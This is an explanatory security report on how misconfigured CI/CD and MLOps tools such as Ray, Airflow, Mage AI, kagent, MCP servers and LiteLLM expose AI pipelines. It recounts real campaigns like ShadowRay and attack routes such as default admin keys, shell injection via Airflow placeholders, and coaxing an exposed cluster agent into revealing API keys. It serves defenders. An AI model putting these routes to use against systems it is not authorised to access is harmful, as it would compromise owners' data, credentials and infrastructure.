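# How misconfigured CI/CD and MLOps tools expose AI systems to attack

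## What these tools do and what counts as a misconfiguration

Companies that build AI systems automate most of the work between a programmer's change and the running product. Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) tools test, build and release software whenever its code changes. GitHub Actions, the build service of the code-hosting site GitHub, is a common example. Machine-learning operations (MLOps) tools do similar work for models. They prepare data, start training, store the trained versions and put one of them into service. Machine-learning code is only a small fraction of a working system, according to Google Cloud's *MLOps* guide. Most of the rest is configuration, data handling, serving and monitoring.

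These tools run code, and nearly all of them hold passwords or keys to other systems, so a wrong setting in one can give an outsider access to the data, the model, the cloud account or the release process. Open administration pages and overly broad permissions are old problems in computer security, but they do more damage in AI pipelines because a single tool often has access to several of these targets.

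### A fraud model, retrained every night

A hypothetical payments company scores every card payment for fraud. It retrains its model each night on the latest transactions because fraudsters change their methods.

An engineer adds a new input to the model, the number of payments a card has made in the past hour, and pushes the change to the company's GitHub repository. A file in that repository, called the workflow, specifies which jobs GitHub Actions runs after a push and with which permissions. The job runs on a machine called a runner. It executes the company's tests, but also the installation scripts of the open-source packages the project uses and any ready-made build steps published by others. The runner holds secrets (passwords, keys or tokens for other systems), in this case a token for the repository and a key to the store where finished builds go.

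The finished build is a container image, which packages the training program with every library it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine. Building the image runs more code, taken from its build instructions. Anyone who obtains the key to the image store can swap the image, and the night's training will run the replacement.

Airflow takes over at two in the morning. It is an orchestrator, a tool that runs the steps of a data or training pipeline in order and on schedule. The steps are defined in a Python file called the DAG (directed acyclic graph). They fetch the day's transactions, check them, compute the inputs, start training and evaluate the result. Many companies give the heavy data work to a platform such as Databricks. Airflow runs whatever Python the DAG contains. According to Apache Airflow's *Airflow Security Model*, it doesn't check or sandbox that code, and whoever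 writes the code can potentially get at the credentials it uses. At the payments company, those credentials are the transaction database's password, a key to file storage and a login for the training cluster, which is more than any other tool in the pipeline holds.

Training runs on a cluster, a group of machines that share the work, using an open-source framework called Ray. Ray accepts jobs over the network and executes them. Anyone who can reach the ports of its dashboard or job service can run arbitrary code on the cluster, as Ray's *Security* page warns. The cluster has a workload identity, a cloud account whose permissions pass to anyone who controls the machines. This account can read the transaction history and write model files.

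An evaluation task then compares the new model with the current one on transactions that neither has seen. If the new model does better, the task registers it in MLflow, the company's model registry. A model registry stores trained versions of models, and deployment systems take the version to serve from it. *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a study of six popular open-source platforms by the software company JFrog, calls the registry the "single source of truth" for an organisation's models. The registry needs to run little code besides its own, but it holds the credentials for the storage containing the model files, and its labels determine which file goes live.

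The serving tool, perhaps Seldon Core, comes last. It loads the chosen version of the model into a container and answers requests from the payment system. JFrog found that most model formats in use in 2024 could carry code that executes on loading, so the serving tool may run whatever code somebody put in the file. Customers' live payments pass through the serving tool, which also has read access to the registry. If the company also uses a commercial language model to write up flagged payments for its analysts, those requests go through a gateway such as LiteLLM, which stores the provider's API keys.

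By breakfast the new model is blocking payments, and no person has looked at it.

### Where a model pipeline departs from an ordinary one

An ordinary software pipeline normally starts a new build when the code changes. JFrog contrasts nightly builds of this kind with nightly training, which follows changes in a dataset. Google Cloud calls this continuous training and says it can start manually, on a schedule, when new data arrives, when the model's performance drops, or when the statistics of the incoming data shift markedly. At the payments company, anyone who can write to the transactions table can therefore change the product without going through code review.

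In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) criticised existing risk-assessment tools for treating training data much like any other file, although someone who alters it can influence the model's decisions far beyond the machine that stores it. This attack is usually called data poisoning, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, rank it among the particularly effective threats to these pipelines.

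A trained model is also harder to inspect than ordinary software. A programmer can read source code and, with some effort, check that a build matches it. A model is largely a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which payments it will let through, so teams measure its behaviour instead. Google Cloud recommends comparing the new model's scores with the current model's, checking that performance holds up across segments such as customer regions, and then trying the model on live traffic before full release. These checks catch models that are bad in general but may miss one that someone has carefully altered. Suppose the test set holds 200,000 payments, 20 of them from a merchant that an attacker controls. A model that newly gets all 20 wrong loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance. The segment check would help only if someone had thought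 to check that merchant separately.

MLOps tools are designed to run users' code, which users often submit directly through a web page, a programming interface or a model file. Build services run users' code too, but most of it arrives through a repository, where colleagues can review it. Ray's developers acknowledge that Ray runs a tuning experiment and the installation of an intruder's software the same way. An intruder who gets past the login on most business software still needs a bug to run programs on the machine, but one who gets into a training cluster does not.

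Misconfigurations may arise partly because machine learning projects start as research. Bitton and colleagues contrast the research pipeline, in which a data scientist works by hand on one machine with a fixed dataset, with the production pipeline, which runs automatically on a cluster connected to the company's live data. Leaving out a login does little harm on a laptop with a sample of old transactions, but on the cluster it exposes the business to attack. The people who make this choice may have no experience building production services, as Google Cloud observes of data scientists.

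### Misconfiguration, flaw or stolen credential

Suppose a stranger is running programs on the fraud model's training cluster. Incident reports often blur how such a thing came about.

A misconfiguration is a setting, chosen or left at its default, that grants more access than the operator intended, even though the program works as designed. For example, an engineer might open the Ray dashboard to the internet to check on jobs from home and never set up a login. If the login were on but a bug in the dashboard let a malformed request bypass it, the problem would be a flaw in the program, and the lasting remedy would be the maker's fix. Even if the settings and the program were both sound, an attacker could log in with a valid token copied from someone's laptop. These problems need different remedies, because a patch does not secure a dashboard that was left open, and closing the dashboard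 does not revoke a stolen token.

Real incidents can combine these causes. If the open dashboard leaks a token that gives an attacker access to the registry, an analyst who classifies the incident by how the attacker first got in will record a misconfiguration, while one who classifies it by how the attacker reached the registry will record a stolen credential. Official terms are also inconsistent. NIST, the US standards institute, generally uses "vulnerability" for both software flaws and configuration issues, but according to its glossary entry for *misconfiguration*, one of its validation programmes uses "vulnerability" only for software flaws.

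LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012), in *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, argued that a software flaw benefits nobody, whereas some weaknesses come with a useful feature whose designer trusted people not to abuse it. They called this software feature misuse. They classed a weakness as feature misuse if the setting that controls it changes the whole feature, and as a configuration issue if the setting changes only the feature's security. Ray's job service is hard to classify this way. Switching it off removes a main function of the product, which points to feature misuse. Requiring a token changes only the security, which points to configuration, but Ray had no built-in token login before version 2.52.0, so operators of earlier versions had to protect the service from outside, through the network or a separate login proxy.

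Ray's maker, Anyscale, has argued since 2023 over whether Ray's lack of a login is a vulnerability. That year, security researchers published five entries on Ray in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) reports that the company fixed four and rejected the fifth, which concerned missing authentication. Because Ray exists to run code for those who can reach it, Anyscale considered the lack of a login neither a vulnerability nor a bug. It also thought a login might tempt users to neglect the network controls that mattered, but promised to add one. Ray's developers still describe the resulting token login as an addition to network isolation, not a replacement for it.

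JFrog considered it unreasonable to require a strictly controlled network, since very few people who deploy Ray can enforce one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-517* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, rates the issue's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and includes the vendor's objection. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*, also includes the objection.

Newer rules settle only part of the disagreement. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, direct the organisations that assign CVE entries to treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, including any default that enables direct exploitation. But the rules also let these organisations exempt defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. Ray's missing login arguably fits both the rule and the exemption. The rules say more clearly that a well-documented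 change from the default by an authorised user should not count as a vulnerability. If the payments company's engineer switches off a login that was on by default, there should be no CVE entry for it, so a scanner that only compares installed versions with the CVE catalogue will not flag it.

### How many break-ins start with a setting

In May 2026 Microsoft used the term "exploitable misconfiguration" for settings that combine public exposure, such as a web page or programming interface that anyone on the internet can reach, with missing or weak authentication and authorisation (the checks on who a user is and what that user may do). The engineer's open dashboard fits this definition. A build token with needlessly broad permissions is a misconfiguration in the wider sense, but it falls outside Microsoft's definition because it involves no public exposure.

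Microsoft reports that more than half of the exploitations it sees of cloud-native workloads (programs built to run in the cloud, typically in containers), including AI applications, stem from misconfigurations. The data come from Defender for Cloud, a security product that Microsoft sells partly to detect misconfigurations, so the company has an interest in the result. The share is only a rough indication, because Microsoft published it without incident counts, a time period or a separate figure for AI.

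Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) gives a much lower figure, attributing 21% of break-ins on Google's cloud in the second half of 2025 to misconfiguration. It attributes 44.5% to weaknesses in third-party software, 27.2% to weak or absent credentials and 4.9% to exposed interfaces. Much of the gap could come from how the two companies classify incidents. Microsoft counts a control panel without a password as a misconfiguration, while Google might count it under absent credentials or exposed interfaces. Adding those two categories to misconfiguration gives 53.1%, which is also more than half. That sum overstates misconfiguration's share, since the credentials category includes weak passwords that attackers guessed. Google's data also cover only a subset of the activity it observed.

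Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, attributed only 7% of its cases on cloud and online-software platforms in the same half-year to misconfiguration, compared with 21% to stolen credentials and 2% to exploited vulnerabilities. Its investigators mostly saw attackers use compromised accounts to target company data, so its figures cover a different set of attacks.

The trend is also unclear. Google Cloud saw misconfiguration's share fall from 29.4% in the first half of 2025. But OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the main risks to web applications, moved misconfiguration from fifth place in its 2021 list to second in 2025, according to MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. None of these figures is specific to MLOps tools.

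### Judging a single setting

Whether a particular setting is dangerous depends mostly on who can reach the tool, what it will run for them, and what its credentials give access to. Percentages are little help in judging this.

In the fraud pipeline, the payment system sends requests to the serving tool on behalf of customers everywhere. Those customers can only obtain a score, and the tool's credentials can only read the registry. If an administrator switches off Airflow's login, which is on by default, everyone on the office network can use its web page. That is a few hundred people at most, but they can do far more damage than the customers because they can start any task in the pipeline, and the credentials behind those tasks give access to the transaction database, the file storage and the training cluster.

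A change in one answer can change another. If the company lets all its analysts upload models to the serving tool, more people can reach the tool, and because a model file can carry code, they can make it run any program rather than just a scoring formula. An outsider can also reach the runner indirectly, without logging in, by slipping code into a package that the build job installs. Credentials can create indirect access too. The training cluster's identity can write the model files that the serving tool loads, so an outsider on the cluster who alters one of those files can run code alongside customers' live payments without an account on the serving tool.

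## Control panels and interfaces left open without a login

An administration page built for one team usually becomes public through a combination of settings that are each reasonable in some context, and rarely because an engineer decided to open it to the whole internet.

### How an internal tool becomes public

If Ray's dashboard listens only on the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect to it. Engineers often make it listen on all of the machine's addresses instead, either so that colleagues can see the page or because the dashboard runs in a container and would otherwise be unreachable from outside it. This lets others in the office connect if the dashboard is on an office laptop, and anyone on the internet connect if it is on a rented cloud machine with a public address, unless a firewall rule blocks the connection.

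Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, found in 2024 that many templates for deploying Ray in the cloud left its dashboard listening on every address, and that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged the same setting. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, written for Ray's maker Anyscale, advises operators to look for this setting in cluster files, container images and installers, and to remove it wherever it isn't needed.

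Even on the loopback address, a tool without a login is not completely safe, because a developer's browser runs on the same machine and also runs scripts from strangers' websites. Ray used to reject requests that appeared to come from a browser, but researchers found that scripts in Firefox and Safari could hide where their requests came from, and that a hostile site could trick the browser into treating the local dashboard as part of that site. A developer who opened a malicious page or saw a malicious advert could then run an attacker's commands without knowing it. The flaw was in Ray itself, and version 2.52.0 fixed it in November 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in August 2026. Saglam points out that a login would also have stopped the attack, because the script could not have known the token.

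On larger systems, the installation package often sets up the public address. Kubernetes, the most common system for running containers across a group of machines, normally gives a program an address that only the rest of the cluster can reach. To let in outside traffic, an operator can request a load balancer, which accepts connections at one address, often a public one, and passes them to the program. Many operators install software on Kubernetes with Helm, whose packages, called charts, include the settings. If the chart requests a public load balancer, installing the software sets one up without the operator asking for it.

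Microsoft found that the default installation in the deployment guide for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, exposed Pinot's main components to the internet through load balancers and required no login. A visitor could therefore query the stored data and manage the system. The guide described the configuration as a reference that users might want to modify, but did not warn that it was insecure.

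Some toolmakers leave logins off by default, partly because a login is a nuisance to someone trying a tool on a laptop. Others require a password but include an example in the setup guide so that the instructions work when copied. If an operator never replaces the example password, anyone who reads the guide can log in.

### Mage AI

Mage AI is an open-source platform that, like Airflow, builds and runs data and AI pipelines. In May 2026 Microsoft reported that Mage AI's official Helm chart by default created an internet-facing load balancer and left authentication off. The web page it exposed included a function for running shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly, so visitors could run programs on the machine without exploiting a bug or having any special skill.

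Those commands ran under Mage AI's service account, the identity Kubernetes gives a program to make requests of the cluster. A pipeline tool may need to start and stop its own jobs, but by default Mage AI's account had roles that effectively made it an administrator of the whole cluster. If the payments company had installed Mage AI on the same cluster as its model registry and serving tool, a stranger who opened the page could have read the passwords of both and replaced either one.

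Microsoft found attackers exploiting this default setup in real deployments, but did not say how many victims there were or what the attackers did. After Microsoft reported the problem, Mage AI turned authentication on by default. Microsoft does not mention any change to the load balancer or the account's roles. If those defaults remain, anyone with a valid login still gets a command line with almost total control of the cluster.

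### Tools that become public only when someone exposes them

Two other tools in Microsoft's report lack a login by default, but their standard installations do not expose them to the internet. One is kagent, an open-source framework for running AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) on Kubernetes. It includes an agent that helps operators manage the cluster by carrying out typed requests, such as starting a new program.

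If an operator makes kagent public, strangers can make the same requests. They can ask the agent to deploy a program with high privileges or to read out credentials belonging to other programs on the cluster. Microsoft showed an agent revealing the API keys for a commercial model service this way. Kubernetes had stored the keys in an encoding that anyone can reverse. The attacker does not need to know how Kubernetes works, because the agent supplies that knowledge.

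AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building groups of agents, has the same gap. On exposed instances, Microsoft found API keys displayed in plain text, and an intruder could also have altered the agents. Microsoft reports no attacks on either tool. Operators have to take an extra step to expose them, which should make public instances rarer, but someone who opens the page to a colleague working from home may not realise that it requires no login.

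Some MCP servers, which connect AI agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol, are also left open without a login. The protocol supports authorisation but does not enforce it. Microsoft found servers on the internet that let anyone use a company's ticketing system, personnel system or private code repositories. These servers carried out each request with their own permissions, without checking what the person making it was allowed to do.

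### ShadowRay

The best-documented attacks on AI tools left open without a login were on Ray. Attackers who could reach an exposed dashboard submitted a job, as a data scientist would, and the cluster ran it. Oligo Security reported the attacks in March 2024 and named them ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines, at organisations including medical companies, video-analytics firms and universities. The oldest trace was a remote command session from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the disputed CVE entry on Ray's missing login appeared.

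Oligo found that intruders could reach passwords for production databases, keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment service Stripe and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some of the Hugging Face tokens would have let an attacker overwrite a company's published models, and so reach anyone who downloaded them. For most of these credentials, Oligo showed only that intruders could have taken them, not that they did. The evidence is stronger for password hashes, the scrambled form in which a machine stores its users' passwords. Ray's job history on compromised clusters shows that intruders read the file of hashes several times.

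The attackers took computing power. Most of the clusters Oligo reported were already running programs that mine cryptocurrency or give an intruder remote control. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 participants in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Oligo estimated that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It seems to have based this on rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for a single machine, so the figure is a poor estimate of what the victims lost or the attackers earned.

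Different attackers were exploiting the same missing login in late 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also from Oligo, describes a campaign that may have begun in September 2024. To find clusters they could use, the attackers sent jobs to Ray dashboards across the internet that made any vulnerable cluster contact them. Further jobs counted the processors on a cluster and claimed about 60% of them, few enough that the owner might not notice. The attackers then used Ray's scheduler, which distributes work across machines, to spread their program to every machine in the cluster. When an attempt failed, they used the error messages in Ray's job logs to correct it.

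The attackers also disguised their programs with the names of ordinary system processes. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while a hidden miner used 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. The attackers used compromised clusters to find and attack other exposed dashboards. They kept their code on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and infected machines checked it for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025. Five days later the attackers were using GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

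Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the intruders copied credentials that gave full control of a live application's database. One compromised server was connected to a network drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. The intruders could have copied all of it, though the report does not show that they did. One cluster had more than a thousand active machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Some compromised machines also ran a tool for knocking other sites offline.

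Both reports come from a company that sells a product for detecting such attacks, but much of their evidence comes from the clusters' job histories and the attackers' public code. The removals by GitLab and GitHub also support the account of the second campaign.

### LiteLLM's master key

The payments company might send requests to commercial language models through LiteLLM, a gateway that gives applications one interface to more than 100 model providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report from the cloud-security company Wiz, explains that a LiteLLM gateway is worth attacking because it can hold an API key for every provider, handles every prompt and reply, and can connect to internal tools through MCP. Someone who steals the provider keys can run models at the owner's expense. In Wiz's tests, an attacker with administrator access could also get the cloud credentials of the machine running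 the gateway.

A single setting, the master key, protects all of this. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the key is the administrator's credential and that setting it also turns authentication on. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway that started without a master key gave every caller full administrator rights, instead of refusing requests or treating callers as ordinary users.

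Version 1.82.0 ended those automatic administrator rights. It did not protect operators who had copied the example key from the setup guide, because their gateways already had a master key and checked it correctly. In September 2026 the guide still used the example key, though a note beside it advised switching to a long random key before putting the gateway into service. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that Wiz also found two common ways of installing LiteLLM that still set the example as the master key.

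Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* describes decoy gateways that received requests with 47 different guessed keys, all plausible defaults, including the example key. Other requests carried no key, which would have worked on an older gateway where nobody had set one.

Operators can replace the key without upgrading, which blocks every attack that depends on knowing the old one. Wiz found a separate flaw in the login check for MCP connections, which accepted any made-up token. Attackers have exploited that flaw too, and a new key does not fix it, so operators need the maker's patch.

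An unsafe default can also make other flaws more serious. LiteLLM let administrators upload Python code to filter prompts and replies, and Wiz used this feature to run commands with full rights inside the gateway's container. LiteLLM's advisory rates the flaw at 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker needs a highly privileged account. That score is reasonable if only administrators know the master key, but it badly understates the risk on a gateway with the example key, where anyone on the internet can have such an account.

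### Who answers for an unsafe default

Anyscale reasons that since Ray exists to run code for anyone who can reach it, the main protection has to come from the network outside the cluster. The company kept to this view after ShadowRay. In March 2024 it released a free tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are unexpectedly open, but it did not add a login. LiteLLM takes a similar position. Its security policy lists attacks that rely on an operator's setup mistake, such as a missing master key, as "explicitly not in scope", according to The Hacker News.

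Anyscale's reasoning is sound if the operator trusts everyone who can reach the cluster. Researchers reply that many people run a tool with its default settings, without knowing what kind of network it was designed for. The industry experts Oligo Security consulted did not know that Ray's dashboard accepted jobs, and had not heard of the CVE entry. Calling the problem a feature also made it harder to find, because many scanners ignore disputed entries. Operators who did learn of the problem in 2024 had no fixed version to install.

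Ray gained a login in November 2025, but it was off by default. Jonathan Leitschuh, a security researcher, reported that default as a weakness, and VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The CVE entry lasted five days. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), VulnCheck withdrew it at MITRE's request because it was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model" and because it conflicted with the earlier entry on Ray. The first reason seems too generous to vendors, since it nearly lets them dismiss a problem by documenting an assumption. The CVE rules that took effect in August 2026 are stricter about insecure defaults but still exempt well-documented ones.

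Mage AI's maker has apparently taken both positions. NVD's *CVE-2025-2129 Detail* (2025) records a report of an insecure default in Mage AI 0.9.75. After seven months of follow-ups from the researcher, the company refused to accept it as a vulnerability and confirmed that it would not address it. The entry doesn't name the setting, but it rates the severity as medium and describes an attack as difficult. If it concerns the same missing login, that assessment was a serious misjudgement, because Microsoft later found attackers getting in through an open web page.

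The makers' arguments do not hold for Mage AI, because its official installer put the tool on the internet. An operator can hardly be blamed for failing to keep it inside a trusted network, and running the installer as supplied is not a setup mistake in the sense of LiteLLM's policy. The maker chose the exposure and was in the best position to remove it, which it eventually did by requiring a login by default. That change shows that a default login was feasible, but not how many break-ins it prevented, since Microsoft gives no figures for before or after.

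The makers of these tools are less to blame when an operator has to act to expose them. An operator has to choose to give kagent a public address, for example, although a login would have limited the damage. Most operators of the public LiteLLM gateways that Wiz tested had evidently set their own key, since more than nine in ten gateways rejected the example one. But an attacker can try the example key on every gateway with almost no effort and get into the few that accept it. A gateway could be designed not to start until its operator had replaced the key, which would protect those operators with little inconvenience to the rest.

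Companies that package other people's tools can also change the defaults. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform has built-in network isolation, authentication and access controls for Ray, so customers do not have to add them.

Ray's developers have since largely accepted the researchers' position. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, conceded that network controls alone were "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments" and promised to make the login the default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for local clusters, but if an operator starts a cluster by hand and no token exists, Ray starts it without a login and logs a warning. Version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster and removes the exception, so Ray will not start without a token.

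The developers were right that a login cannot replace network controls. Ray's tokens never expire, and they cross the network in readable form unless the operator adds encryption, so an eavesdropper could copy one and keep using it. Operators can still run version 2.61 without a login, but they must disable the login on every machine and every connecting client. The cluster then logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code on it.

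## Airflow: stored secrets and tasks that run commands

Airflow has required a login by default since version 2.0 came out in December 2020, almost five years before Ray offered one. But a login alone doesn't limit what users can read and run once they are in. In the fraud pipeline, the analysts who check each morning whether the night's run finished use the same web page as the engineers who wrote the DAG, and the pipeline's passwords are stored behind that page.

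### What each part can read and run

Airflow consists of several programs. In version 3, which Apache Airflow's *Architecture Overview* describes, the scheduler determines when each task should start, and workers run the tasks. The DAG processor reads the DAG files, which are Python programs, by executing them. The API server provides the web interface and the programming interface. The triggerer, which is optional, waits for outside events, such as the end of a long job on another system, so that a worker does not have to. The metadata database holds the state of every task and the stored connection details.

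When workers run on separate machines, many operators assign tasks through Celery, a general-purpose Python system for distributing jobs. Celery needs a message broker, according to Apache Airflow's *Celery Executor*. The broker, usually Redis or RabbitMQ, holds the scheduler's messages until a worker picks them up. Operators can watch the queue on a web page called Flower.

| Part (version 3) | What it can read | Does it run DAG authors' code? |
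|---|---|---|
| API server | Metadata database, including stored credentials | No |
| Scheduler | Metadata database | No, but tasks may share its machine |
| DAG processor | DAG files and metadata database | Yes |
| Triggerer | Metadata database | Yes |
| Worker | DAG files, and stored credentials through the API server | Yes |
| Message broker | Tasks waiting for a worker | No |

The damage a malicious task can do depends on where it runs. On a small installation, tasks share a machine with the scheduler, so a DAG author can take over all of Airflow. On a Celery worker, one task can interfere with others on the same machine. Kubernetes separates tasks better by giving each its own container. But in every setup, anyone who can write one DAG can change all of them, according to Apache Airflow's security model. If the payments company lets an intern add a DAG for a weekly report, the intern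 can also alter the nightly training and use its credentials.

People who only use the web interface have narrower rights. Viewers can read task logs and information about DAGs, and regular users can also start runs. Users who configure connections can use some connection settings to make a worker execute code. A feature for testing connections carried the same risk on a larger scale, and Airflow has disabled it by default since version 2.7.0.

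### Where the secrets leak

Fishbein (2021), in *Misconfigured Airflows Leak Thousands of Credentials from Popular Services*, a study for the security company Intezer, examined Airflow installations that anyone on the internet could open. Fishbein found credentials for Slack, PayPal, Amazon's cloud and other services at companies in finance, health, energy and several other industries. The study gives no count of installations and mostly covers versions that were already old.

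The most common leak was in the DAG files. Programmers had typed passwords straight into the Python code, including one for a production database, and Airflow's web interface displays that code.

An Airflow Variable is a named value that any DAG can look up. Variables suit settings such as the number of days of transactions to train on, but teams also used them to store passwords and tokens.

Passwords for other systems belong in a Connection, which has separate fields for the system's address, user name and password. Airflow encrypts the password with a secret called the Fernet key before saving it. But a Connection also has a free-form field named Extra, for whatever else a service needs, and Fishbein found an Amazon cloud key there that visitors could read in plain text. Some of Airflow's own add-ons expect credentials in Extra, so operators who put them there are not always being careless.

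Airflow also leaked passwords through its logs. Before version 1.10.13, when an administrator added a credential from the command line, Airflow wrote it to a log that web users could read. The last source of leaks was the configuration file, which one setting makes visible in the web interface. Fishbein often saw the Fernet key there. Anyone with this key can decrypt the stored passwords, but only if they also obtain a copy of the metadata database.

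Airflow 2 made login compulsory for both the web interface and the API. It also cleaned up the logs and made operators choose some settings that previously had risky defaults. But it could not stop teams from putting passwords in their DAG code. In August 2026, Or Sahar, a researcher at the website-security company Reflectiz, reported in *Who Let the DAGs Out?* that users with the ordinary Viewer role, who cannot access Connections and Variables, can still fetch the complete source code of any DAG. Sahar calls this an insecure default that the project does not plan to change.

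Until version 3.3.0, a user with permission to read one Airflow DAG could also see the source of any other DAG in the same file, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Airflow security advisories*. Airflow's developers fixed this, but users with permission to read a DAG can still see its code, including any passwords in it.

The number of secrets Airflow stores is also growing. According to Releasebot's *Airflow Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of software announcements, version 3.4.0 came out on 6 November 2026 alongside a finished add-on that runs language-model calls and AI agents as ordinary tasks and keeps the provider's API key in a Connection. An orchestrator that uses the add-on therefore holds the same kind of key that makes a LiteLLM gateway worth attacking.

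### How a form field becomes a command

Suppose the payments company lets its analysts rerun the nightly job for an earlier date. An analyst types the date into a form, and a task uses it to find that day's transaction file. The engineer built the task with BashOperator, a ready-made task type that passes a line of text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The engineer's line contains a placeholder, which Airflow replaces with the date just before the task starts.

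The shell receives the engineer's text and the analyst's as a single line, with nothing to mark which part came from whom. If the "date" contains characters that separate commands, the shell runs whatever follows them as a new command, on the worker and with the worker's access to other systems. A placeholder that refers to a Variable has the same weakness. An attacker who alters the Variable doesn't need permission to start the job, because the scheduler starts it at two in the morning and uses the altered value.

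Editing a Variable injects commands only if a DAG puts that Variable into a command. Editing other Variables can still do harm. Fishbein saw one organisation that kept the names of its container images in Variables, so a visitor could have made Airflow run a different image.

Airflow's own developers have made the mistake more than once. One of the example DAGs they distributed passed the run's name, which users can type, to the shell. Reflectiz reproduced the attack on version 2.3.4. The developers fixed the example in version 2.4.0 (CVE-2022-40127), and current versions reject run names like the one used in the attack.

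Airflow's manual also showed how to put a run's parameters into a shell command without quoting them, that is, without marking them as plain text. The Apache Software Foundation published two entries about this in 2026, CVE-2026-30898 and CVE-2026-42252. Both cite the same correction to the manual, but one lists the affected versions as those before 3.2.0 and the other as those from 3.0.0 to before 3.2.2. The difference matters little in practice, because upgrading brings the corrected manual but does not repair a DAG copied from the old one. Teams therefore have to check their own code whichever version they run.

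Sahar objects that no CVE entry covers commands that arrive through a Variable, and that no scanner flags them. This is because Apache Airflow's security model makes the DAG's author responsible for checking users' input. The project treats such an injection as its own flaw only if a user can cause it when the author has written no unsafe code, or if the official manual recommended the unsafe code. The rule is reasonable, because Airflow cannot distinguish text that an author means as a command from text that an author does not. But under this rule, a company's analysts can be able to run commands on its Airflow workers even when Airflow is fully updated.

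Version 3.4.0 lets authors write DAGs in YAML, a plain configuration language. In these DAGs, Airflow fills in placeholders only in the fields the author has marked, which makes the accident less likely. Existing Python DAGs work as before.

### Open installations in 2026

Sahar used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for Airflow installations that still had no login. It returned 178 results. Most were decoys, which researchers set up to attract and record attackers, and only a handful were genuine production systems.

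That number is encouraging, but it measures only one kind of exposure. The search finds a page that version 1 shows without a login and later versions put behind one. It misses installations that require a login but accept one of the well-known username and password pairs from Airflow's quick-start setup. Sahar did not test for those because she would have had to log in to strangers' systems.

The systems she found were leaking secrets in the ways Fishbein had described five years earlier. On one, a Variable held credentials for the accounting service QuickBooks, which would have given an outsider about 100 days of access to a company's invoices, customers and bank transactions. On another, belonging to a construction-management platform, the DAG code contained a database password and a private access key. Someone had already accessed that system and left a Variable designed to query the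 metadata service, the internal address from which a cloud machine fetches its credentials.

A third installation, running version 1.10.9, held three Variables that Sahar attributes to an attacker. Two contained commands that failed, apparently because the attacker copied them without checking that they worked in that version. The third contained a complete script for listing files on internal servers not reachable from the internet. Sahar concludes that someone was using Airflow to explore the company's network. She may be right, but a Variable only stores text, and she does not report that any task ran the script.

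The most serious case involved a company that sets ticket prices for more than 30 clients, including major sports teams and venues. In April 2026 it was running Airflow 1.10.15 with no login and no encryption. Sahar could see the list of DAGs, credentials for the clients' ticketing systems, employees' email addresses and the layout of the company's cloud network. The task logs and the data that tasks passed to each other contained ticket barcodes. She calls the credentials and barcodes live, although she did not try any.

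Everything beyond that is inference. Sahar argues that an intruder could have used a task to get the machine's credentials from the metadata service and then entered the cloud account, because the exposed network layout indicated that the machine was on Amazon's cloud and Airflow tasks can run commands. She did not try this, and she did not see the permissions that would determine what the credentials could access. She also suggests that a thief could copy a barcode from a log and resell it, causing the real buyer to be turned away at the gate, but she reports no such theft. She had no contact at the company and reported the problem through national computer-emergency teams. The installation has since gone offline.

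Supporting programs were open far more often than Airflow's main page. Shodan data from July 2026 showed 211 internet-reachable Redis brokers behind Airflow clusters, and 198 of them (94%) answered without authentication. Anyone who can read a broker's queue can see the names and arguments of waiting tasks. Write access is more dangerous because workers run the tasks they find in the queue. An old flaw, CVE-2020-11981, let an attacker supply any command this way. Reflectiz found that Airflow 2.10.4 blocks such commands, but that an outsider with access to the broker can still read the queue and insert tasks.

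None of the roughly 2,600 Flower pages asked for a login, but this figure is harder to interpret because Flower works with any program that uses Celery, and Sahar does not explain how she separated Airflow's pages from the rest. She also describes the 2,600 as open monitors, so her search may have excluded pages with a login. Neither figure is representative of Airflow installations in general, since careful operators keep the broker and Flower on an internal network, where Shodan cannot reach them.

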